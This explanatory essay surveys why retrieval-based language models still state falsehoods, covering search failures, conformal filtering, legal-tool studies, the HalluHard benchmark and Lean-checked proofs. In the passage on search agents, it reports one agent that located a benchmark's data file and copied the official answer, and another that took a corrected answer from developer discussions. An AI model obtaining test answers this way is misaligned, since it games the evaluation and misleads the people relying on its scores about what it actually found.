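The rates below are made up to show how losses accumulate. Each rate is the share of cases that meet a condition, among those that met all the earlier ones.

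| Condition | Success rate | Share of questions remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The collection contains the answer | 95% | 95% |
| The search finds it | 85% | 81% |
| The retrieved passages are enough to settle the question | 90% | 73% |
| The source is correct and current | 95% | 69% |
| The model follows the source over its own memory | 95% | 66% |
| The citation supports the sentence | 90% | 59% |

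No condition fails more than 15% of the time, but 41% of questions don't get a correct and supported answer. To give correct and supported answers to 99% of questions, the system would need an average success rate of about 99.8% on each condition.

Not all of the 41% are fabrications, since the system may abstain or answer correctly from memory. How easily the system can detect a failure depends on which condition fails. If any of the first three fails, the passages don't establish the answer, and a careful reader could notice this before answering. If either of the last two fails, comparing the answer with the passage would reveal it. A wrong or outdated source is harder to detect because the answer and the passage agree.

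### Searching for evidence

Companies now often use search agents, which are models that write a query, read the results and decide whether to search again. *Evaluating the Search Agent in a Parallel World* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,608 questions about invented future events involving real people and organizations. The agents couldn't answer from memory because the events were beyond their training data. Instead of a real search engine, they used another model that wrote news snippets based on a fixed list of facts. The agents combined the evidence well when they were given all of it, but when they had to search, they often collected too little and were unreliable at judging whether they had enough to stop.

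The invented events also kept agents from finding the test's answers online. *Glasseek* (2026) describes an agent that suspected its question came from the DeepHalluBench test, downloaded the test's data file, and found the question there with its official answer. Another agent found a correction to a test's official answer in an online discussion among the test's developers and users. A score based only on right answers would give both agents full credit, although neither had found independent evidence.

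Sometimes the collection contains the answer but the search method can't return it. Many systems turn each document and query into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the documents whose embeddings best match the query's. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that if embeddings have a fixed length, any large enough collection has combinations of documents that no query can return together as the top results.

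The length of the embeddings limits which combinations of documents a query can return. Suppose each embedding is a single number, so that four documents lie at four points on a line. The two documents nearest to any query are always next to each other, so a query can return only three of the six possible pairs. If a question requires the first and third documents, no query will return exactly those two. Longer embeddings allow more combinations, but for any fixed length, there will be combinations that no query can return once the collection grows large enough.

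Weller and colleagues estimated how large a collection can be before some pairs of documents become impossible to return. They adjusted the numbers in each list directly, without requiring them to represent any language, so their estimates are a best case. Extrapolating from small cases, they estimated that lists of 512 numbers can handle every pair in a collection of about 500,000 documents, and lists of 4,096 numbers can do so for about 250 million. The web is much larger, but people don't ask questions that need every possible pair.

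They also built a deliberately simple test from 50,000 short descriptions of people's likes, with questions such as "Who likes apples?" Each question had two relevant documents. Leading embedding models found fewer than 20% of the relevant documents in their top 100 results, while an old keyword-matching method did far better. This collection is much smaller than the estimated limits for embeddings of the usual length, so the theorem alone can't explain the failures. The models' training probably contributed. Developers can avoid the limit by matching keywords, giving each document several embeddings, or having a language model reread the candidates.

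### When the passages don't settle the question

A search can return relevant passages that don't contain enough information to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call a set of passages sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definite answer. An evaluator can judge this without knowing the right answer. They found that large models usually answered correctly when the passages were sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when they weren't. Insufficient passages could be worse than none. Gemma, a smaller model from Google, gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no passages and to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Retrieval apparently made it answer more often without supplying the information it needed.

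Telling a model not to guess can greatly reduce how often it fills in information that its source lacks. Earn Honest Dollar, a company that runs an online marketplace for AI services, tested 16 language models on pairs of web pages (*Calling the AI bluff*, 2026). The pages in each pair were identical except that one lacked a piece of information, such as a product's current price. Both contained a decoy, such as the old price. The models filled in the missing field 70.7% of the time, but only 20.2% of the time when the prompt also told them to leave such fields empty and not to guess. With that instruction, the best models made one error in about 36 attempts and the worst made 19. The company ran each model only once, so small differences between models mean little, but the overall drop is too large to be due to chance.

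The strongest models seem to do well when there is no decoy nearby. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) used 204 questions to test whether models invent a figure that a long document doesn't contain. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing one 98.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%.

A harder decoy is a true document that answers a slightly different question. Suppose a user asks who was mayor of a town in 2019, and the search returns a reliable article about the mayor elected in 2023. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) tests this systematically. A model rewrites each of 400 questions so that the answer changes, and a separate check confirms that the new answer is wrong for the original question. The researchers then add documents that support the new answer and ask the search agent the original question. Filtering out unreliable sources would not help, because the added documents are correct and the agent has to detect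 that they concern another question.

### Following the source or trusting memory

A sufficient passage can still be false. Joren and colleagues call a passage sufficient if it supports a definite answer, so a page that names Toronto as Canada's capital qualifies. Whether the system then answers falsely depends on whether the model relies on the page or on what it learned in training.

In *ClashEval* (2024), Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou measured how often language models adopt a wrong value from a document when they already know the right one. They asked six models more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, and supplied documents in which they had altered the correct value. In the worst cases, models that knew the right answer adopted the document's wrong value more than 60% of the time. The models did this less often when the altered value was far from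 the truth, and more often when they had been less sure of their own answer.

Requiring a model to always follow its source can conflict with the goal of truth, because the model will copy the source's errors. But a model that always relies on its memory will ignore a correct document about something that changed after its training. The model needs some way to judge whether the source or its memory is more likely to be right. It could use evidence such as the source's date, the plausibility of the source's claim, or its own confidence before reading the source.

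Training with search can make this worse, because an agent rewarded for citing a false page learns to rely on similar pages. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trained a search agent with rewards that depended partly on its citations, and warns that misinformation in the collection can shape what such an agent treats as true.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Retrieval seems well suited to legal research because the sources are public, well organized and easy to cite. For *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put about 200 legal questions to three commercial tools in 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that didn't support it.

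Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of queries, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33%. GPT-4, which answered without retrieval, hallucinated on 43%. Retrieval therefore reduced hallucinations but did not eliminate them, although some vendors had advertised their citations as hallucination-free.

These rates are percentages of all questions, including those without a complete answer. Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer or none to more than 60% of the questions and a fully accurate answer to about 20%. Nearly half of its complete answers were therefore hallucinated, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI, although the two tools had similar overall rates.

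In one case, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, which came from a 1992 Supreme Court decision. The system's source was real and did contain the test, but the Court had overruled that decision in 2022.

These results show that retrieval from an authoritative collection is not sufficient for truthful answers. They describe products from 2024 and are not evidence of how often current versions fail.

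### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reuses many of those legal questions in a broader test of whether models' citations support their claims. Its 950 opening questions include 250 each on legal cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and asks a natural follow-up question, so the tested model gives three answers in total. The prompts require a citation next to each factual claim.

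Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions for each of the first three subjects and checked up to five claims from every answer. Their automated judge first searches for the cited source. If the source exists and the citation details are right, the judge reads the text, including PDF files, to see whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails. For programming, the judge counts the whole answer as hallucinated if it installs or imports software that doesn't exist, calls a nonexistent function, or passes invented options to a real one.

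The table gives the resulting rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
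| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The paper's introduction gives a rate of about 30% for both models with search, but its detailed results support that figure only for Claude Opus 4.5. Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average rate but reduced GPT-5.2-thinking's by less than a third. With search, the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2-thinking on legal questions and for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming.

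On research questions, Fan and colleagues reported the two kinds of citation failure separately.

| Model | Citation wrong or nonexistent | Claim not supported by source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the invented references, but many claims still cited a real work that didn't fully support them. Subtracting the citation failures from the overall rates for research questions puts such cases at about 46% of claims for GPT-5.2-thinking with search and 23% for Claude Opus 4.5. For example, one model wrote that the SimpleQA test covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the correct paper, but the paper requires answers that don't change over time. A reader who only checked that the reference existed would have missed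 this error.

On the three subjects with citations, errors also became more common later in the conversation. One cause may be that a model treats its own earlier mistakes as fact. On research questions, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. On programming questions, errors became less common, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

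### What the HalluHard rates measure

Fan and colleagues conclude that web search doesn't resolve hallucination even in the best models. Other results seem to contradict this, including one they report themselves. GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, which is close to the maximum because about 3% of the official answers are wrong.

Longer answers can also be accurate on easier subjects. On three tests of long factual writing, OpenAI reported that 0.7% to 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong when it could browse the web, and 1.1% to 3.7% when it could not. These results alone could make the problem seem nearly solved, just as HalluHard alone could give the impression that a third of what a model with search writes is false.

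The tests measure different things. OpenAI's figures concern whether claims are correct, mostly on subjects that the web covers well. HalluHard covers specialized subjects and requires a claim to have support in the source cited for it, so a true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination. In the legal part, a wrong year or page number in an otherwise correct citation also counts as a failure, as does a description that the source only partly supports. The share of claims that are false must therefore be lower than the HalluHard rates, though the paper doesn't measure by how much.

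The rates without search are the hardest to interpret. The model had to provide precise references from memory, which few people could do, and the prompt gave it no reason to leave a claim uncited. The rates with search are more relevant to ordinary use, but they partly reflect the tools available. The models couldn't open PDF files from links, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model with better access might have cited the same papers accurately. Still, the models fabricated when they described the details of papers they couldn't read, even if the cause was a missing tool.

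Errors by the judge can't explain the result. Two postgraduate students labeled over 120 claims, and the judge agreed with them on 87.9% of its decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5%. If every disagreement had been a false alarm, the 29.5% failure rate for Claude Opus 4.5 with search would still be about 17%. The sample came from only ten answers on research questions, so the judge's accuracy on law and medicine is less certain.

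HalluHard is therefore good evidence that the last of the six conditions often fails, at least for models released in late 2025. It is weaker evidence of how often their users read something false. A lawyer who has to file the citation needs the stricter measure, but someone who wants to know roughly how a medical treatment works may care mainly whether the explanation is right.

### Is retrieval an oracle?

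In *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary*, Wang, Shi and colleagues make a much stronger claim for retrieval. They claim that it can escape the limits on what any computer program can answer, and that it offers an "absolute escape" from hallucination. They model a system with retrieval as an oracle machine, a program that can put any question to an outside source, the oracle, and receive an answer in one step, even if no program could compute that answer.

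The theorem has two parts. In the first, a model without an oracle receives a question about its own output, and the oracle's answer contradicts whatever the model outputs. The correct answer is defined as the oracle's answer, so the model is wrong. This is another version of the diagonal argument. In the second part, a model with access to the oracle repeats the oracle's answer to every question, so it never makes an error.

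The second part of the theorem is true by definition. If the correct answer is whatever the oracle returns, a model that copies the oracle can't be wrong. If the oracle were a document collection that named Toronto as the capital of Canada, Toronto would be the correct answer and the same proof would apply. To conclude anything about truth, we must also assume that the oracle has an answer to every question and that all of its answers are true. These assumptions correspond to the first and fourth of the six conditions. The theorem also doesn't address the other four, because its model always receives the answer it needs and repeats it exactly.

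Even an accurate collection of documents would not overcome the computability limits, because a finite collection, its search software and the model together are still one program. Adding documents can correct the program's answers to particular questions, but no finite collection can list the answers to infinitely many questions about whether programs halt.

Wang and colleagues' experiments illustrate the difference between an oracle and a database. They list about 98.6% accuracy for a system that relied on retrieval alone, but only 76.5% robustness when 15% of the data was noisy. A version that also learned from what it retrieved scored 92.3% on robustness. An oracle that defines the truth can't contain noise, so the theorem doesn't cover the case these experiments tested.

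A complete and correct register can work like an oracle for questions such as people's birthdays, if the system always finds the right entry and copies it accurately. But the obstacle to answering those questions was missing information, not computability.

### Faithfulness to a source and truth

Most tests of retrieval systems measure faithfulness, which is whether the supplied documents support the model's answer. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a ranking by the company Vectara, which has tracked since 2023 how often models add unsupported claims. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with retrieved documents.) On such a test, a model would score higher for accurately repeating a false document than for correcting it from memory.

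The six illustrative rates show what perfect faithfulness checks could achieve. Suppose the system abstains whenever the passages don't settle the question, and withholds every answer that departs from its source or carries a citation that doesn't support it. If 5% of sources are wrong, as in the table, the system answers about 62 of every 100 questions, 59 correctly and 3 incorrectly. The error rate among its answers is 5%, the same as the share of sources that are wrong, and further improvements in faithfulness can't reduce it.

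Requiring a second source to agree can reduce false answers. Suppose a system answers only when two sources agree, each source is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases, so even if they always give the same wrong answer in those cases, fewer than 0.3% of the system's answers are false. This calculation doesn't hold if one source copied the other, as web pages often do. The two then always agree, and the error rate stays at 5%.

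If a system takes all its facts from documents and repeats them accurately, its error rate can stay below 1% only if fewer than 1% of the claims it accepts are false.

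## Checking claims before they are stated

A system can enforce a low error rate by checking each answer before the user sees it. A generator proposes an answer, and a separate procedure, the checker, accepts or rejects it. If the checker rejects every proposal, the system abstains.

The generator then doesn't need to be truthful. If the checker uses the complete birthday register described earlier, even a program that proposes every date in order, starting with 1 January, will reach the right date without stating a wrong one.

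To make no errors at all, such a system needs a checker that rejects every falsehood the generator might propose. If errors only have to be rare, the requirement depends on the generator. Let p be the share of proposals that are right, a the share of right proposals that the checker accepts, and b the share of wrong ones that it accepts. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

(1 − p)b / (pa + (1 − p)b)

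Suppose the checker accepts every right answer, so a = 1. If the generator is right 60% of the time, the checker must accept fewer than about 1.5% of wrong answers to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 1%. If the generator picks birthdays at random, the checker can accept no more than about one wrong date in 36,000 for the same error rate.

A small flaw in the checker matters more if the generator can try many times. If the checker has a 1% chance of accepting each wrong answer, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one of 100 wrong answers is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

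The checker compares answers with a specification, such as a register or a set of rules. The specification must also be correct, because the checker will accept any falsehood in it.

### Errors add up in long answers

If an answer makes 100 claims and each is independently right 99% of the time, the whole answer is right only 37% of the time. For the whole answer to be right 99% of the time, each claim must be right 99.99% of the time. Real errors may cluster in a few answers, so more answers have none, but at 99% accuracy per claim, answers still contain one false claim on average.

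In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) had GPT-4 write short biographies and checked every claim. At most about 30% of the biographies were free of false or unverifiable claims. Rejecting every biography with such a claim would have meant rejecting most of them, so Mohri and Hashimoto deleted individual claims instead.

### Choosing what to delete

Their method, conformal factuality, has five steps:

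1. A model answers a set of questions, a program splits each answer into separate claims, and people label each claim true or false.
2. A scoring method rates how reliable each claim seems. For example, it can generate five more answers to the same question and count how many contain the claim.
3. For each labeled answer, the developer records the highest score of any false claim. Deleting everything at or below that score would remove every falsehood from the answer.
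4. The developer sorts these n recorded scores from lowest to highest and chooses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff. Here α is the failure rate that the developer will tolerate.
5. For each new answer, the system deletes every claim that scores at or below the cutoff and joins the rest into a text.

With probability at least 1 − α, every claim left in the new answer is true. This guarantee requires the new question and the labeled ones to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order.

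With 30 labeled answers and α = 10%, the position is 31 × 0.9 = 27.9, which rounds up to 28, so the cutoff is the 28th score. The new answer also has a highest-scoring false claim, though nobody knows which one it is. Under exchangeability, that claim's score is equally likely to have any rank among the 31 scores. With probability 28/31, or about 90%, it is among the lowest 28, and the cutoff then removes every false claim.

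If α = 1%, the position is 31, but there are only 30 scores, so the method has to delete everything. A 1% failure rate requires at least 99 labeled answers.

The guarantee is an average over questions and over possible sets of labeled answers, so it doesn't hold separately for each question. The method could fail on most obscure people and still meet its target if users mostly ask about famous ones. The success rate also depends on which answers are labeled. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split 50 questions in half, the success rate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits.

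An empty answer also counts as a success, because it contains no false claims.

### How much of the answer survives

In the first tests, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter raised the share of error-free biographies to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. In a biography of the journalist Michael Valpy, it deleted an exact date of birth and a claim about award nominations but kept the description of his career.

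Stricter targets remove far more. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied the method to agents that could search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. The table gives the paper's results for GPT-6 Luna with a target of 95%. An answer counts as fully supported if a checking model finds support for every claim in it.

| Question set | Fully supported without the filter | Questions still answered | Claims kept | Fully supported among remaining answers |
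|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 81% | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 65% | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | 85% | 51% | 43% | 96% |

For every 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the unfiltered agent gave 65 fully supported answers and 35 with at least one unsupported claim. The filter left about 15 fully supported answers, 2 with an unsupported claim, and 83 blanks. It met the 95% target because blanks count as successes, but 11% of the answers a user would receive contained an unsupported claim.

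Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) reports that an earlier test with less flexible searches kept only 4% to 31% of claims at the same target. Both tests used just 60 questions from each set, half of them to choose the cutoff, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

These losses come mostly from the scores. A perfect score would rank every true claim above every false one, and the filter would delete only falsehoods. Rehman and Yeh's score measures how closely a retrieved passage matches the search query and how closely the claim matches the passage. A sentence with the wrong year can match the passage almost as closely as one with the right year, so a cutoff high enough to delete the false sentence will often delete the true one too.

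The guarantee can also fail when the model or its settings change. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose cutoffs using labeled claims from GPT-4 and applied them to claims from other models. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) found that changing how randomly the same model picks words, or how precisely it stores its internal numbers, can also break the assumptions behind the guarantee.

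The method's last step, deletion, leaves fragments, and developers often use a language model to join them into readable text. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that this model can add new fabrications after the check. Deleting one step in a chain of reasoning can also leave later steps without support, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

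### The Licensing Oracle

Where a database covers the topic, a checker can look claims up instead of scoring them. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, built such a system for questions about US rivers. Its knowledge graph contains 118,047 facts, each linking a subject to an object through a relation, such as one river to another through "has tributary".

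The system retrieves relevant facts from the graph, and a language model writes an answer. A program then converts the answer's claims into the three-part form used in the graph. If any claim is missing from the graph or breaks a rule such as "a river's source is higher than its mouth", the system replies "I don't know". Otherwise, it gives the answer.

| System | Questions | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
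| Gemma 3 4B alone | 7,839 | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned on the facts | 17,725 | 8.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B, fine-tuned to abstain | 17,725 | 8.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite alone | 12,174 | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with retrieval | 23,781 | 89.5% |
| Retrieval from the graph with the oracle | 16,626 | 89.1% |

Fine-tuning means further training on a specialized set of examples. The oracle was no more accurate than ordinary retrieval, but it helped with the other 11% of questions. Ackermann and Emanuilov report no false answers, which implies that the system abstained on all of these, whereas the ordinary retrieval system could not abstain. A smaller test, with 595 questions about which philosophers influenced each other, gave nearly the same results.

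The comparison with fine-tuning is weak because the fine-tuned model was much smaller than the one with retrieval, the systems answered different numbers of questions, and each result comes from a single run. The paper puts random guessing at 20%, since each question had five options, so a score of 8.5% is worse than chance. Something other than missing knowledge, perhaps the format of the model's answers, probably affected that score.

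The absence of false answers is also largely built into the design, because the researchers counted an answer as false if the graph didn't support it, and the system withholds any such claim. Whether the answers are true depends on the graph's accuracy, and a language model had filled in about 15% of the graph's attributes. If that model made up a river's length, the oracle would approve claims that used it.

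Ackermann and Emanuilov call the oracle "necessary and sufficient" for avoiding hallucination in domains with structured knowledge. It isn't necessary, because a program could look up the answer in the graph and insert it into a fixed sentence, with no language model to check. They concede that other architectures remain possible.

The oracle is sufficient only if the graph is correct, the program converts every claim accurately, and the approved claim answers the question. The evaluation assumed perfect conversion. The system also can't resolve an ambiguous name, so it could approve a true statement about one Colorado River when the user meant another.

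The system reportedly rejected only 50% of claims that broke the rules, which is hard to reconcile with the guarantee. Under the published procedure, such a claim can pass only if it is in the graph, so either the graph contains contradictions or the figure covers only the rule check.

### A proof that nobody had to trust

Mathematics has much stronger checkers. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step, so it doesn't matter whether a careful mathematician or an unreliable language model wrote the proof. Checking a finished proof also avoids the computability limits described earlier, which apply to deciding whether a statement has a proof.

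On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the 17-million-line proof with Claude, and Lean's users certified it as correct a day later. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they had to establish.

They began with the statement of the hypothesis. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal version that experts had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement more than a year before the proof appeared, so nobody had to rely on Alpöge or Claude to write one.

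Dozens of people then confirmed that the code compiled. Two independent tools compared its final theorem with Mathlib's statement and found them identical. Finally, several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. They ran on an exported copy with no active code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with them.

Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that a separate check of all 175,187 files confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The check is important because anyone can prove a statement in Lean by adding it as an axiom. For example, if a file included an axiom that a stranger was born on 1 January, the kernel would accept a proof of that date.

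The check did not require anyone to understand the proof. Rubinstein also used AI models to help write a guide for human readers. Two days after the release, when the Lean proof was already complete, the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

The remaining risk is a fault in the checkers. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says that people found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel for many years, until AI models became good at finding them in 2026. In response, he wrote con-leche, a checker formally proven never to accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Con-leche and another such checker accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

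### What the kernel cannot check

The kernel verifies that a proof proves the formal statement, but it can't determine whether that statement matches what its author meant. Suppose someone wants to prove a property of every even number greater than 2 but accidentally writes "every even prime greater than 2". There are no such primes, so the statement is true whatever the property is. Lean will accept a proof of it, even though the proof doesn't help answer the intended question.

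A formal proof can also cover less than the accompanying text. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, examined the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI had released the month before. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only an intermediate result. OpenAI had not claimed that Lean had checked the main result, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it.

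People therefore still have to read the formal statement, including the definitions it uses, but this is much less work than reading the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, people had to check a short statement and its definitions instead of 17 million lines of proof.

### When the checker is another model

Most subjects have no checker like Lean's kernel. Software has partial checkers, such as package indexes, which show whether a package exists, and tests, which show whether a program works on particular inputs. Neither shows that a program is correct in general. Developers often use another language model to judge a biography or a medical explanation.

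In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, the model that wrote the answers also labeled the claims used to set the cutoff and measure the results. The 95% target therefore refers to claims the model labels as supported. A model that consistently gets a fact wrong may state the falsehood and then label it as supported. Human labels can also be unreliable. Mohri and Hashimoto labeled their data themselves because they found extensive errors in earlier work by paid annotators.

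Chen and colleagues tested how well judges detect plausible falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite some true claims as false ones and kept only the rewrites that the model rated as mistakes it might make. As the share of rewritten claims rose from zero to half, the share of error-free answers after filtering fell sharply, below the target. Adding similar falsehoods to the labeled data brought the share of error-free answers back to the target but left many more answers empty, because the scores separated true claims from false ones so poorly that the cutoff had to remove both.

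Larger judges were not reliably better. In the Qwen3 family, a judge with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as one with 32 billion at preserving the information needed to answer the question. A small model trained to decide whether one text supports another matched or outperformed the general-purpose judges, using less than a hundredth of the computation. Chen and colleagues gave all the judges a reference text that contained the answer, so the results don't show how well a small judge would do without one.

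Even a fairly accurate judge can leave errors in a long answer. Suppose a judge, like the one Obeso and colleagues used, catches 81% of false claims and wrongly flags 16% of true ones. If the system deletes every flagged claim from an answer with 95 true claims and 5 false ones, about 80 true claims and one false one will remain. If the judge's misses are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one false claim remains. To catch all five in 99% of such answers, the judge would have to detect 99.8% of false claims.

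## Are necessary conditions more useful than architectures?

The requirement that a judge catch 99.8% of false claims applies whatever the judge's design, whether it is a language model, a person or a program nobody has written yet. Much of the writing on hallucination is instead about the faults of the current architecture (the arrangement of a system's parts) or proposals for a new one. The architecture usually blamed is the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all chatbots.

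### What a condition can do before anyone builds

A necessary condition can still apply after an architecture has been replaced. Das and Srivastava leave out a model's internal workings so that their results on innovation could hold for architectures and training methods that nobody has discovered yet.

A condition can also rule out a proposal before anyone pays for it. Suppose a company plans a model without search that will answer at least 95% of questions about people's birthdays and get fewer than 1% of its answers wrong. If the training text lacks the answers to 20% of the questions, the model can abstain on at most 5% and must guess on at least 15%. However many layers the model has, nearly all of those guesses will be wrong, which makes about 16% of its answers wrong.

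By the same calculation, the quantity to measure is the share of questions that the training text can't settle. Outsiders often can't measure it because developers rarely release the training text of commercial models. Even developers have to estimate the missing mass and miscalibration indirectly, though Das and Srivastava point out that they can easily estimate the innovation rate.

Stating the premises also makes disagreements easier to locate. Xu and colleagues say hallucination is inevitable and Kalai and colleagues say it isn't, but they differ mainly over the premise that a model must always answer. A reader can decide whether that premise fits a particular product.

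### A precedent from communication engineering

In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, a rate above which no code can transmit messages reliably. If a channel flips 11% of bits at random, its capacity is half a bit of message for each bit sent. A message of 1,000 random bits therefore needs about 2,000 transmitted bits, and no code can send it reliably with 1,500. Practical codes came close to Shannon's limit only in 1993, when researchers in France introduced turbo codes, but engineers had known for 45 years how much room for improvement remained.

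Shannon also proved that suitable codes exist for every rate below capacity, so engineers knew they could approach the limit. Theorems about hallucination give engineers much less reason for optimism. Suzuki and colleagues' method makes errors rare but needs an impractical amount of text, and the procedure that nearly attains Kalai and Vempala's minimum error rate is useless as a language model.

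The premises are also harder to check. An engineer can measure a channel's noise by sending known bits and counting the errors. The lower bounds depend on whether the facts missing from a training text follow a pattern, and there is no equally simple test for that.

### The case against starting with conditions

Some necessary conditions are true but not very informative. One is that a system needs some access to the facts it states, which few serious proposals violate. Another is that something must separate a system's right answers from its wrong ones, which nearly restates the goal. This second condition becomes informative only when it includes numbers, such as the share of wrong answers that a probe would have to catch.

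A theorem can also be too weak to matter. In the earlier example with 1,000 truths and a million unseen statements, a second bound by Das and Srivastava holds with 99.9% probability. But it only guarantees a hallucination rate of at least 0.03%, which a developer aiming for less than 1% could ignore.

Other theorems depend on unrealistic premises. In the framework that Das and Srivastava take from Kalai and Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. By this definition, a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it states something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true.

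The most practical objection to necessary conditions is that they don't tell anyone how to build a system that meets them. Researchers introduced retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, well before Kalai and Vempala published their theorem. In the results on HalluHard and SimpleQA, search and abstention cut error rates substantially.

This is a good argument against waiting for theory, but a weaker one against the conditions themselves, because each method works by meeting a condition. Search supplies missing facts, and abstention stops the model from guessing at them. Without the theory, a developer whose error rate stops falling can't tell whether the product has a fault or has reached a limit.

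### Must a transformer hallucinate?

Some critics think the limit lies in the transformer. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, call transformers "coherence engines" because they must always add another token and their attention mechanism relates tokens only to other tokens. They add that pretraining rewards a model for resembling human writing, whether or not the writing is true, and post-training rewards polished, complete answers. They argue that nothing in this process refers to the world, so when the training text gives too little guidance, the model fills the gap with something fluent. They think people avoid this because people understand things through time, mood and practical concerns, an idea they take from the philosopher Martin Heidegger.

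Ackermann and Emanuilov give the example of a prompt that says Aristotle learned about celestial motion from Galileo and asks how this influenced his philosophy. A model may answer as if the premise were true, because both names often occur near words about astronomy and philosophy, even though Aristotle lived some 1,900 years earlier. The same model often gives the right dates for both men when asked directly. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that current models are less likely to make this mistake, but they attribute the improvement to "scaffolding" that hides the defect without removing it.

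In *Incentives or Ontology* (December 2025), Ackermann and Emanuilov argue against Kalai and colleagues' claim that scoring rewards guessing. They say a model can't choose between guessing and withholding an answer, because it can only produce the next token. In their view, a low probability indicates that a phrase has few precedents, not that the model has detected a gap in its knowledge. They say "I do not know" has "no internal correlate", so abstaining is just another learned phrase. They conclude that only an external check, such as their Licensing Oracle, can eliminate hallucination.

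A transformer has to produce a token, but that token can be the start of "I don't know", so having to continue a text doesn't force the model to make a claim. It makes no difference to the user that the phrase is learned, as long as the model produces it on the right questions.

The claim about internal correlates is testable. It would be false if a model had internal features that differed between questions it can and can't answer, and if changing those features changed whether it declined to answer. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they strengthened the features for familiar names, the model named a sport for a person it didn't know instead of declining. Their evidence covers only a few prompts and one model, but one counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every transformer.

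GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA also show that a model's abstentions can depend on what it knows. GPT-5-mini was right far more often on the questions it chose to answer than on those it answered only when told to guess.

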